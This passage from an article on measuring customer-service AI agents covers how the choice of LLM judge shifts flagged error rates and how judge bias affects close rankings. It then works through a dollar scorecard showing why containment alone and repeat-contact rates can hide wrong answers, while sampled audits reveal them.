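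The choice of judge also changes the measured error rate a lot. T-Tech had four models judge the same two agents. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 each flagged about 14% of the imitator's answers and 9% of the final agent's. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged about 5% of the imitator's answers and less than 2% of the final agent's.

All four judges ranked the agents in the same order, so a company can compare two agents using one judge with some confidence. But if a contract charged a vendor for each flagged answer, changing the judge could cut the bill by two thirds or more.

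Rankings become unreliable when the agents are close in quality. A judging model's bias, such as the tendency to favour longer answers, can outweigh a small real difference. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combined a cheap, biased judging model with audits of a sample to choose among several models. This method picked the best one 32% of the time overall, and 45% of the time when auditors checked half the cases.

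An agent can reach the right outcome by luck, so checking the final result doesn't replace reading the conversation. At the food-delivery service Keeta, Jiang and colleagues inspect every decision in a conversation, so one that ends well can still count as a failure. They also count an appropriate handoff as a correct outcome.

### A scorecard for two agents

A company can combine these measurements by assigning a dollar value to each result. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 conversations, each contained conversation saves $6 of an operator's time, and each wrong answer costs $60.

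| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Contained conversations | 850 | 780 |
| Right answers among them | 750 | 765 |
| Wrong answers among them | 100 | 15 |
| Saved on handoffs | $5,100 | $4,680 |
| Cost of wrong answers | $6,000 | $900 |
| Net result | −$900 | $3,780 |

A leads B by seven points on containment, although B gives more right answers. A's extra 70 contained conversations save $420, but its extra 85 wrong answers cancel out that saving if they cost an average of about $4.94 or more each. The company can therefore choose B without knowing exactly what a wrong answer costs, as long as it is sure the average is more than $5.

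It does need to count the errors, and repeat contact would be a poor way to count them. Suppose 10% of customers with right answers get in touch again within a week about something else, and 40% of misled customers come back to complain. The repeat-contact rate is then 13.5% for A and 10.6% for B, a gap of only three percentage points, even though A makes almost seven times as many errors. If half of the complaints come in by phone and the company doesn't link them to the chats, the gap shrinks to one point.

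Even a flawed audit does much better. In a random sample of 200 contained conversations from each agent, a perfect reviewer would find about 24 wrong answers from A and four from B. If the reviewers miss a third of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the right answers, the company would estimate a loss of $1,150 for A and a profit of $1,785 for B. Both estimates would be inaccurate, but B would still be far ahead.

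At the same invented prices, with a single $60 cost for each conversation with any critical error, T-Tech's final agent would be worth $1,452 more per 1,000 conversations than the imitator. Higher containment accounts for $132 of that, and fewer critical errors account for the other $1,320.
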